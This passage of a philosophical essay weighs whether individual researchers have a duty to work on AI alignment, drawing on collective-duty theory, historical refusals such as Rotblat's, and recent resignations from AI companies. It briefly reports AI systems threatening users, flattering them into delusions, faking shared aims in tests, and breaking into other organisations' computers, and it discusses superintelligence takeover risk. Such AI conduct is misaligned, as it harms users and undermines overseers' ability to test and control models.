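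This is a sensible way to run a laboratory, but to settle how many laboratories should work on alignment, the duty would have to fall on a larger group. The philosopher Janet Kourany compares the scientific community to a trade union, which can win changes that no single worker could. The whole community could control what research gets done by refusing to do one kind or insisting on another. Politi points out that unions have representatives and rules, and that accounts of the responsible scientific community rarely explain who would represent it.

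Collins's theory poses a serious difficulty for assigning the duty to a whole research field. Gendreau (2020) explains in a review of *Group Duties* that Collins divides groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives, and that only collectives have both shared goals and a shared procedure for making decisions. She holds that only collectives can have duties. OpenAI, the University of Toronto and the British government all qualify, but "machine-learning researchers" don't. On this view, saying that the field has a duty to solve alignment is a loose way of saying that its members should organise, or that the organisations they work for should act.

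### Which groups experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts whose risk estimates came up earlier, also asked which organisations should deal with the risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can change their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

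The experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The study defines responsibility by an actor's obligation (how far it should lead efforts against the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources), and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm).

For nearly all of the 24 risks, the median score for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about the same. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Many experts reasoned that everything later depends on the developers' design decisions. One dissenter, discussing discrimination by AI systems, thought that a manufacturer blamed for knife crime would make only blunt knives, and that users should therefore bear more of the responsibility.

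These scores are reasonable evidence about capability and causal influence. People who study AI should know better than most whether a developer or a hospital is better placed to fix a faulty model, but they have no similar authority on who is obligated to fix it. The study describes the disagreement about responsibility as "largely normative", since whether to hold a cloud-computing company responsible depends partly on how much weight one gives to distant causes. It also collected only one score to cover causal influence, capability and obligation, so a 5 could mean that developers caused the problem, that they can fix it, or that they ought to. Being able to fix a problem doesn't by itself create a duty to do so.

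The list of actors didn't include individual researchers or universities as such. Of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at a leading AI company. So most of the panel was assigning responsibility to other people. They may well have been right, but their answers can't show that an academic who could work on alignment is free to leave it to the companies.

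The companies also have an incentive to neglect the duty. A developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the loss itself, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. According to the study, dividing responsibility among many actors can leave none of them responsible.

### "My contribution makes no difference"

If companies and governments have the main duty, a researcher might say that one person more or less makes no difference to an effort on that scale. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned this way about climate change in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He could find no principle that forbids a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car, because one drive causes no harm. He thought governments had the duty to fix the problem and individuals should press them to do it.

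Derek Parfit rejected this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand wounded men dying of thirst in a desert, and a thousand people who each have a pint of water. If they all pour their pints into a cart that is driven out to the men, each man gets a pint. Any one contribution gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more, which he wouldn't notice. Parfit thought it would be absurd to conclude that nobody has a reason to contribute. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no perceptible difference on its own. Similarly, he thought people can have a duty to do something because it belongs to a set of acts that together help others.

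This seems right about the water, where every pint adds something. It is less helpful if the researcher's work might add nothing, either because the team would find the answer without her or because it would never find it.

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) deals with such cases by looking at expected effects. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens farmers kill. But a customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average her purchase leads to one more chicken being killed.

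Suppose a researcher is considering spending a year on a safety method that takes exactly 1,000 researcher-years to develop, and that everyone else's total contribution is equally likely to be any whole number of years from 500 to 1,499. Her year then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the method. Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty relies on the same kind of reasoning. If she has good reason to believe that others will contribute 5,000 years, or only 50, her chance is close to zero. Kagan's argument therefore can't establish in advance that every contribution is worth making.

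Julia Nefsky criticises Kagan for assuming that some individual act must always make the difference. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. The act must not be superfluous, meaning that when the person acts, it must still be possible that the outcome will fail to come about at least partly because too few people act that way. Someone who adds a pint to a half-empty water cart is helping, but someone who adds a pint to a cart that is already full isn't.

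Alignment research currently seems to meet this condition, because people might fail to solve the problem in time partly for lack of work on it. It would not meet the condition if the problem were impossible to solve or if enough people were already working on it. But Nefsky's account gives the researcher only a reason to join in, and she may also have a reason to help hospital patients. To compare the two reasons, she probably has to go back to expected effects.

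Politi describes Frank Hindriks's view that people must join a collective effort only if their actions have a good enough prospect of success. This may excuse a junior researcher from trying to mobilise her whole profession, since few people would listen to her, but a famous professor could not use the same excuse.

### What happens if someone else takes the job

The researcher might be easy to replace even if her work matters a great deal. Suppose an alignment team and the hospital each have one post and a runner-up who would take it if she didn't. The invented figures below show how many useful projects each person would finish in five years.

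| Post | The researcher | The runner-up | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Hospital software | 10 | 4 | 6 |

She would finish ten projects in either job, but she adds three times as many at the hospital. On these figures, she should still choose alignment if an alignment project does more than three times as much good as a hospital project, but not if it does only twice as much.

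How much the researcher adds also depends on what the runner-up does next. If the alignment runner-up takes a post at another safety team that would have stayed empty, and finishes five projects there, the researcher's arrival adds seven projects to the field instead of two. If he goes into capabilities research, hiring her could make matters worse. An employer with more money than good applicants might hire both of them, in which case all ten of her projects are extra.

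Counting one's share of what a team achieves can easily lead to the wrong choice. In another of Parfit's examples, four people can save a hundred miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself, in which case a fifth person will take your place on the platform. Saving the ten is better, because the hundred will survive either way and the ten will die if you join the four. But if each of the four gets credit for 25 lives, joining them looks better than saving ten.

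In practice the researcher rarely knows who the runner-up is or what he would do next. Schwenkenbecher holds that a person who shares a joint duty must contribute until she has good reason to believe that enough others are doing so, or that too few ever will. Someone who leaves the burning car before she knows whether there are enough people to lift it has failed in her duty, even if the others lift it without her. "Somebody else will do it" is a good reason for a researcher to turn down an alignment post if the employer has named a strong second choice, but a poor one if she is only assuming that there is one.

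Replaceability can also be used to defend taking a harmful job. In a well-known 1973 example, Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only the difference he makes counts, George should accept. Williams objected that George is responsible for what *he* does in a way that he isn't responsible for what the other chemist does. The researcher could give the same reason for refusing the capabilities job. Williams's point is harder to use in defence of the hospital job, because she doesn't need to turn down alignment research to avoid doing harm herself.

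### Fair shares and other people's shares

Suppose alignment needs 400,000 researcher-years and 50,000 people could do the work. An equal split would be eight years each. If only 10,000 are willing, each would have to give forty years, or a whole career. Does each willing person owe eight years or forty?

Liam Murphy's answer, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), would be eight. He treats helping others as a shared project and argues that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. It seems unfair for the researcher to lose her other ambitions because 40,000 people would rather do something else.

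But suppose two children are drowning in a pond, and one of the two adults beside it walks away. Most people think the other adult must save both children if she safely can, even though her fair share was one. She can complain about the adult who left, but the second child has done nothing to deserve to drown. This is a strong objection to Murphy's view when the extra sacrifice is small. It is weaker when doing other people's share would take decades, so it doesn't show that the researcher owes forty years.

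Collins's membership duties also grow when other members neglect theirs. Schwenkenbecher suggests limiting this by weighing each person's sacrifice separately against the good the group can achieve. Willing researchers may then have to do more than an equal share, but none has to make a disproportionate sacrifice because others refuse to make a small one.

Nobody can calculate an equal share of the work on an unsolved problem. If alignment takes 10,000 researcher-years, 50,000 people could finish it by giving about ten weeks each, but if it takes ten million, each of them owes 200 years. Murphy's rule gives a researcher a clear limit only if somebody can estimate the total, and estimates of alignment's difficulty differ by far more than this factor of 1,000. A limit on what any one person must give up is more useful to her, because she can judge her own sacrifice without knowing how hard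 the problem is.

A researcher might owe less if more people were willing to help, and some potential helpers may be waiting for others to move first. *Beyond individualism* (Collins, 2019) argues that when people could do more good together than separately, each has a duty to signal that they are willing to coordinate. A researcher could tell colleagues that she would leave her current field if twenty of them came too, which is far less demanding than leaving alone. Joint calls for slower development by employees at AI companies can also work as such signals.

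Employees of an AI company have the most immediate reason to ask what individuals must do when a group fails in its duty, because their employer is a group that can have duties. If the company neglects safety, an engineer who has never worked on safety may have to raise the matter with her managers, and with the board if they ignore her. If the company still does nothing, she has to decide whether to keep building its systems.

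## The case for refusing or stopping the work

Some people would tell that engineer to stop building them. If nobody knows how to make a technology safe, they argue, the first duty is to avoid creating the danger, and any duty to solve the problem comes second. This position requires less of most people than the others do. A duty not to build something is a perfect duty, but people can fulfil it by doing almost anything else. The researcher choosing between job offers would only have to refuse the capabilities job. She could take the hospital job, however hard alignment is and however good she would be at it. The position requires much more of people who already work at an AI company, and it's unclear whether those who work on safety there have to leave too.

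### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb and thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on their bomb, he asked to go home, and he left on Christmas Eve.

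Rotblat had justified his work by the risk that Germany would build a bomb, and he left when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Most of his colleagues stayed. He thought the most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some wanted to put off the moral questions until after the war, some feared for their careers, and most were content to let others decide what to do with the bomb.

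Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos did not stop the bomb, which the laboratory first tested less than seven months later. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he couldn't persuade any of them to follow. If only the difference he made counts, he might as well have stayed. But he did avoid taking part in killing the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and anyone who sympathises with Bernard Williams's chemist George will think that matters even though just as many people died.

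Joseph Rotblat became influential more than a decade after he left the Manhattan Project. He signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. Having left the project probably made people more willing to listen to him. But people who think AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years can't count on having as long as he did.

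### Giving up a technology before it exists

Rotblat withdrew from a project that was nearly finished. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people to stop much earlier. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that their products might copy themselves and small groups could make them without rare materials. He proposed "relinquishment", or limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and cited the United States' 1969 decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. Joy had always believed that more reliable software made the world safer, but he wrote that if he came to believe the opposite, he would be morally obliged to stop working on it.

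Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that broad relinquishment would drive the work underground. The least responsible people would carry on, and everyone else would lack the knowledge to defend themselves. He accepted narrower bans, such as one on machines that can replicate in the natural environment. Joy's proposal was too broad to be practical. It would have meant giving up a large part of modern biology, and few biologists could have said which of their experiments it covered.

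A much narrower proposal has done better. In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, as gloves do. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids, but a mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to notice it, and the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not attack it. The scientists thought that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that containment measures would not be reliable enough.

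Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror life themselves, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up trying to make a mirror cell. Her decision is good evidence that researchers can refuse promising work because of what it might lead to. But the scientists refused under unusually favourable conditions, none of which holds for AI. A mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, few laboratories could have attempted it, and nobody was about to make a fortune from it. They could also keep most of the benefits, because they didn't ask anyone to stop making drugs from mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

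### The proposed moratorium on climate research

Refusing can also mean going on strike. In *The Tragedy of Climate Change Science* (2021), Bruce Glavovic, Timothy Smith and Iain White argued that governments had broken an unwritten contract with scientists. Society was supposed to fund research and act on the results, but after three decades of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), emissions were still rising. They thought neither gathering more evidence nor turning to advocacy would work, so they called for a moratorium on climate change research, including IPCC assessments, until governments were willing to act.

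Critics objected that a strike works when the employer needs what the strikers produce, and that governments reluctant to cut emissions might be glad to see the reports stop. They also pointed out that many people still use the research. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know how fast the sea is rising, whatever its national government does about emissions.

The proposal that climate scientists stop work differs from Rotblat's decision because climate scientists don't cause climate change. If they stop, they withhold their help without reducing the danger. Likewise, an alignment researcher at a university who stopped work in protest at government inaction would not reduce the danger from AI. The same objections would apply to her, but not to someone who stops making AI systems more powerful.

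### The argument for halting AI development

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want everyone to stop making AI systems more powerful. MIRI spent many years on the mathematics of alignment, but in January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

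In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training without knowing what goals they are producing. Such a system would end up with goals somewhat different from the intended ones. If it were also a superintelligence, far more capable than people at nearly everything, it would have reason to take resources that people need to live, and people couldn't stop it. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching early versions fail, but nobody would survive this failure to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They call for an international treaty with strict monitoring of advanced computer chips, because if one country or company stopped alone, the others would carry on.

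Developers have often replied that alignment researchers need powerful systems to study. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this made somewhat more sense in 2015. Since then, AI systems have threatened users, flattered them into delusions, and pretended in tests to share their developers' aims, and nobody fully understands why. Yudkowsky and Soares think existing systems could keep researchers busy for decades, so anyone who built AI only to study it can now stop. This is convincing if the problems of today's systems resemble those of much more capable ones. If new problems appear only at higher levels of capability, stopping would mean researchers learn about them later, though they would also be safer in the meantime.

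The two don't claim that alignment is impossible in principle, and the case for a halt can hold even for someone much less certain than they are that everyone would die. Suppose the chance is 10 percent, and a one-year halt would let researchers lower it to 9 percent. With eight billion people alive, the halt would save 80 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year, so the halt would be worthwhile even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year. If the halt lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million lives in expectation, and someone who expects AI to cure most diseases quickly could reasonably oppose it.

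The science writer Philip Ball rejects the premise that AI could destroy humanity, arguing that the AI industry itself imposed this story, according to the summary of his view in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. If he is right, people have little reason to refuse the work on those grounds, though they might still refuse it for other reasons, such as its military uses. His suspicion fits companies that try to impress investors by exaggerating the power of their products better than it fits employees who quit their jobs over the danger.

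### Resignations from AI companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to do it carefully.

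A conversation about Anthropic's plans for the coming year convinced Coxon to resign. He recalled that some people in the conversation no longer expected governments to regulate in time or countries to cooperate. He had assumed that the whole of society would take superintelligence seriously as it approached. He planned to stop taking part and tell people why, but had no idea what to do after that. This account comes from *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 summarising interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that New York magazine published that October. By 5 October, Coxon had a tentative proposal. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports that he told the New York City Council that "maybe we need some kind of slowdown on the frontier", to give researchers time to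 work out how to control the models.

Two of Anthropic's safety researchers agreed with much of what Coxon said but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment work, added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers only have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Coxon and Hubinger could both be acting rightly, because they had different jobs. Coxon made models more capable, so his departure may slow Anthropic down a little, as he wants. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would probably build the same models with less idea of how to align them.

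Earlier resignations had various causes. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, left in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the month before, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI and was down to about 16. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 after seeing "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, mainly over its plans for advertising.

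People who leave don't always stop building AI. Leike and Coxon both went to Anthropic. The Decoder notes that former OpenAI safety researchers had founded Anthropic because of similar worries, and that it became OpenAI's biggest competitor. Someone who leaves a dangerous project to run a more careful version of it hasn't refused the work in Rotblat's sense, and may have given both companies a reason to hurry.

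### Asking for everyone to slow down

Many employees at AI companies would rather see the whole industry slow down than leave it. In July 2026, staff at leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 1,100 people signed it, and Nolan gives a later figure of more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support a mechanism that would help to "deliberately pace" AI development, which is much less than the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want.

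An employee can sign this letter and go to work the next morning without contradicting herself. She may think that the race is too fast, that her own company would achieve nothing by dropping out, and that a rule covering every company would solve this problem. But if she gives the lack of such a rule as her reason for continuing, she should support one when she gets the chance, including inside her company. She does very little if she signs the letter but ignores her employer's lobbying. A New York legislator complained in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that technology companies often say one thing and pay their lobbyists to do the opposite.

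In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also called for slower development, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would only help China. Each company had been able to argue that its rivals would carry on if it stopped. That argument is weaker now that the rivals say they would like to slow down too, although they may not mean it, and Chinese developers have not promised to slow down. Like Rotblat, employees who accept the argument should keep checking whether its factual premise is still true.

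### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares many of the fears of those who resigned, but joined Anthropic in November 2025. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, where he studied the risk that AI systems would seek power. At Anthropic he would help write the document describing how its AI model, Claude, should behave. He said this might be the best way for him to help, because the task suited his skills and would grow more important as AI systems gained influence.

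He was frank about the case against the work. He thought the technology had at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play a serious part in this. He believed that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everybody. In his view, even cures for diseases and faster economic growth would not justify the risk. The only viable justification he saw was that somebody else might build superintelligence anyway, and he thought that in a wiser world nobody would let any of these companies try.

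Carlsmith still thought that Anthropic did more good than harm. AI companies can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of the models' dangers, set an example of careful practice and support regulation. He believed that Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that this outweighed its part in speeding up the race. He wasn't sure, and he was wary of relying on Anthropic to do good things that would badly damage its business. He also didn't think his decision depended on whether Anthropic did more good than harm. A new employee normally adds to whatever an organisation is doing, good or bad, but a particular job can do good even if the organisation does harm.

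He also acknowledged that his project to improve what the document says won't help much if the main danger is that AI systems won't follow it. And he worried about adding to the large share of safety researchers who already worked at Anthropic, but he accepted that drawback.

People often defend working at AI companies by saying that AI systems will be worse aligned if careful people opt out. This defense combines two arguments. A company may argue that if it stops, less careful companies will take the lead, and an employee may argue that if she leaves, her company will become less careful. The employee's argument can be right even if the company's is wrong, because a company that shouldn't exist may still be safer with her in it. But her argument depends on what her replacement would do, and it doesn't work for someone in Coxon's old job, whose skill lay in making models more powerful. Nor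 does it justify the researcher taking the capabilities job, unless she expects to use the position to change what the company does.

### When safety work is complicity

Complicity means knowingly contributing to a wrong that others carry out. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved so many planes that no single crew made much difference to the firestorm. He argues that the airmen were still accountable for it, because each intentionally took part in what they did together. On this view, a safety researcher can't excuse her part in building a system by showing that the company would build it without her.

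Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that complicity comes in degrees and is sometimes justified. One of their cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Leaders of the genocide controlled the camps and used stolen aid to regain strength. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that November, while other sections stayed because the refugees needed doctors. All of them knew that their work helped murderers as well as the sick, but they disagreed about whether treating the sick justified it.

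A safety researcher at an AI company has a similar choice. How much she contributes to the danger depends on her role. If she publishes a method that any developer could use, she contributes little to her employer's next model in particular. If the company can't release a model until she approves it, she is part of the release process and has to be able to refuse.

#### Influence

David Robinson helped draft the framework OpenAI uses to judge whether its models are dangerous and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He resigned in autumn 2026 because he thought OpenAI waited for things to go wrong before fixing them. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his view that it was next to impossible to change this from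 inside while the company was moving so fast. In an interview with NPR's Scott Simon, republished by the member station WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he compared what was needed to an airport, where one tired mechanic's mistake doesn't bring down a plane.

Kokotajlo told New York magazine that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everybody, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. The Decoder reports that when employees objected to the company's military contracts, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that."

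These accounts come mostly from people who left, and people who found they could change things had less reason to leave. OpenAI says it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, and Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' computers. But OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Employees and outsiders may have influenced how these companies build AI, but there is much less evidence that they have influenced whether they build it.

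Researchers have more power when they act together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. An anonymous contributor to the online discussion *Do you work at an AI lab?* urged worried staff to strike until their employers dropped capabilities research in favour of alignment. Another replied that a few strikers would lose their jobs, which is probably true, but 700 would be hard to replace.

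Someone who stays to have influence should decide in advance what would show that she has none. Kokotajlo described the usual reasoning as a kind of moral debt, in which the company gains power by building dangerous technology and promises to do good with it later. As long as it has competitors, it can keep postponing the good it promised. Carlsmith says he would leave if he concluded that joining was a mistake, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, but he names no event that would settle either question. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, has said that in uncertain cases he would ask what a pause could accomplish politically. This is sensible, but a company can almost always find a reason not to pause yet.

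#### Legitimacy lent to the company

Respected safety researchers also make a company look more trustworthy. The Algorithmic Bridge suggests that AI companies keep worried employees partly because "it's good business to be seen caring about not killing everyone". Outside advisers can have the same effect. According to 不懂经, Anthropic invited dozens of religious thinkers to confidential meetings about the morals of its models, and several left unsure whether their views would affect anything. The Catholic writer Luke Burgis declined because he suspected the company wanted moral credibility for a direction it had already chosen.

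A researcher can reduce this effect by speaking openly. Nobody who reads Carlsmith's explanation would take his joining as a sign that Anthropic is safe, and Hubinger and Marks did more to damage that impression than most outsiders could. Before joining, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he said that losing the freedom to write would be a strong reason to leave. But few people who read a company's advertising will see such statements. A researcher who isn't allowed to criticise her employer can't correct the impression, so she needs a lot of influence to make up for it.

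#### Safety work that makes AI more powerful

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues, showed how to train an AI system by having people choose which of two examples of its behaviour they preferred. The researchers wanted a way to teach systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method on its language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method made models better at doing what users asked, but it also made ChatGPT possible, which brought enormous amounts of money into the race to build more powerful AI.

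Whether work like this helps depends on how much sooner dangerous systems arrive because of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team's work lowers a 10 percent risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, but also lets the company release its most powerful system a month earlier, and that losing a month of preparation raises the risk by two tenths of a point. The team has then increased the overall risk, even though its work succeeded as intended. If another company would have developed the same method within a few weeks, most of the harm and most of the benefit disappear.

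Some safety work carries less of this risk. Testing a model for dangerous abilities does little to make it more useful, unless the company uses the results to improve it. A researcher can also avoid part of the problem by working outside the AI companies. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* describes the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where the physicist Mike Winer and his colleagues look for mathematical ways to predict what an AI system will do. Companies could still use the center's results to build stronger systems, but its staff don't have to help with the next release, and they can criticise the companies without risking their jobs.

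#### Financial interest

Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public could value it at nearly $2 trillion, according to Nolan. At that price, an employee who owns one hundred-thousandth of the company would have shares worth nearly $20 million. If her job is to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, an honest answer could cost her much of that.

Carlsmith decided to take Anthropic's shares for the time being so that he could give money away, and also for security, family and the freedom to fund his own work. He accepted that the shares might bias him and said he would manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. When others criticised this decision, an Anthropic employee replied that he had never noticed his own shares affecting what he argued for at work. This is weak evidence, because people don't usually notice their biases. The employee also said that his friends,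 his status and his wish to belong probably influenced him more than money did. That is plausible, and selling the shares wouldn't remove those influences, but it would remove the financial one.

The companies have sometimes used money to keep people quiet. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company told him he could lose shares he had already earned unless he promised not to criticise it. He refused to sign and eventually kept the shares, but he couldn't have known he would, and a colleague with children and a mortgage might well have signed.

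Promising to donate the shares solves only part of the problem, since someone who hopes to save thousands of lives with them has even more reason to want the price to rise. A company could instead pay the people who judge its models entirely in cash, at the same total value, so that they lose nothing by recommending a delay. The researcher could ask for this, and for the right to publish her criticisms, before signing a contract for an alignment job.

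## Whether difficulty excuses inaction

Suppose an alignment team accepts those terms and offers the researcher a job. She might still turn it down because she thinks alignment is too hard. As before, she could mean that the work takes too much effort, requires too much sacrifice, is unlikely to succeed or is beyond her ability. Philosophers have written a good deal about effort, mostly about whether it reduces blame.

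### Effort and blame

If you promise to go to a friend's piano recital and then stay at home, he will probably resent it less if there was a snowstorm that night (Hartford 2022, *Difficulty & quality of will*). Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, defends the general idea that how much blame or praise someone deserves depends partly on how difficult the act was and how much she had to sacrifice to do it. An act can take great effort even from someone who will almost certainly manage it. In one of Nelkin's cases, Drew needs enormous effort to refuse another drink, but she has so much willpower that she will refuse it 99 times out of 100.

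In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford holds that an activity is difficult for someone if and only if it requires intense effort from that person. On her view, complexity makes a task difficult only by making people work harder at it. A conversation in one's native language is very complex, but it isn't difficult because it takes hardly any effort.

Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, replies that effort explains only some difficulty. Carrying furniture down the stairs takes a lot of effort, but in another ordinary sense the job isn't difficult, because you will almost certainly succeed. Elite violinists put full effort into both Paganini's caprices and slightly easier pieces, but the caprices are more difficult because the violinists are more likely to make a mistake. Von Kriegstein proposes that difficulty in this sense is a low probability of success.

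He imagines a dying boy, Peter, who wants his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire with the wood, and his mother to hit two home runs in her softball game that weekend. Neither parent does it. The mother has a good excuse, because home runs are hard to hit however much you want to. The father doesn't, although his task required more effort.

Von Kriegstein leaves open whether his account can explain blame, since he is mainly interested in what makes achievements impressive. But the example fits the researcher well. If she joined the alignment team, worked hard for ten years and solved nothing, she would be like the mother, and nobody could reasonably blame her. If she refuses to work on alignment because it would take a lot of effort, she is like the father, since she can read the papers and run the experiments if she chooses to. Effort is an especially poor excuse in her case because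 building reliable software for a hospital would be hard work too.

Hartford thinks the father is to blame because only his unwillingness stood in the way, so his failure shows that he didn't care enough. The mother might have failed because caring so much made her nervous. In Hartford's view, people deserve blame for acting with too little concern for others, and difficulty reduces blame only when it casts doubt on whether they did. So if you miss the recital because you find it exhausting to pretend to support your friends, the exhaustion doesn't excuse you.

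Whether difficulty is an excuse becomes more complicated when it affects what people believe. Hartford compares two men who think that gay people deserve punishment. Felix grew up in nineteenth-century England, where the law, the church and everyone he respected supported that view. Sammy lives in present-day America and has heard the arguments for gay rights, but he is too contemptuous to consider them. Both would find it very hard to change their minds. Hartford thinks only Felix's difficulty can reduce blame, because his bad attitude came from his circumstances, while Sammy finds it hard to change his mind because of his bad attitude.

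Critics could answer that Felix was just unlucky to become a blameworthy person. Hartford replies with the example of Oscar, a gay man of Felix's time who shares his belief, undergoes excruciating treatments to change himself, and thinks he would deserve punishment if anyone found out. Oscar's belief is as false as Felix's, but it hardly shows malice. If so, we can't judge someone's concern for others from a false moral belief alone.

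Computer science has people like Felix and Sammy, though they are much less at fault. A student whose professors all treated AI catastrophe as science fiction has some excuse for never looking into it. A student who can't get through an article on the subject because he despises the sort of people who write such articles has a weaker excuse. The researcher has neither excuse, because she has read the arguments and finds them plausible.

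Another view, which von Kriegstein attributes to Bradford, is that difficulty doesn't affect how blameworthy anyone is. People who hold this view have to explain why the snowstorm seems to matter. They could say that difficulty is a rough clue to how much somebody cares, and that it affects when we should express praise or blame. For example, you might thank a bad-tempered colleague warmly for a small kindness because you hope he will do it again, without thinking it was worth more than anyone else's.

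The researcher doesn't need to settle this, because both sides are discussing blame, not whether she has a duty. The effort required would remove that duty only if it were great enough to be a serious sacrifice.

### Sacrifice and psychological difficulty

In *Utopophobia* (2014), the philosopher David Estlund calls a moral theory "harsh" if it demands more strain or sacrifice than morality really does. Harsh theories are therefore false by definition, so if acting would require a large enough sacrifice, there is no duty to act and inaction needs no excuse. Estlund doesn't say how large the sacrifice must be.

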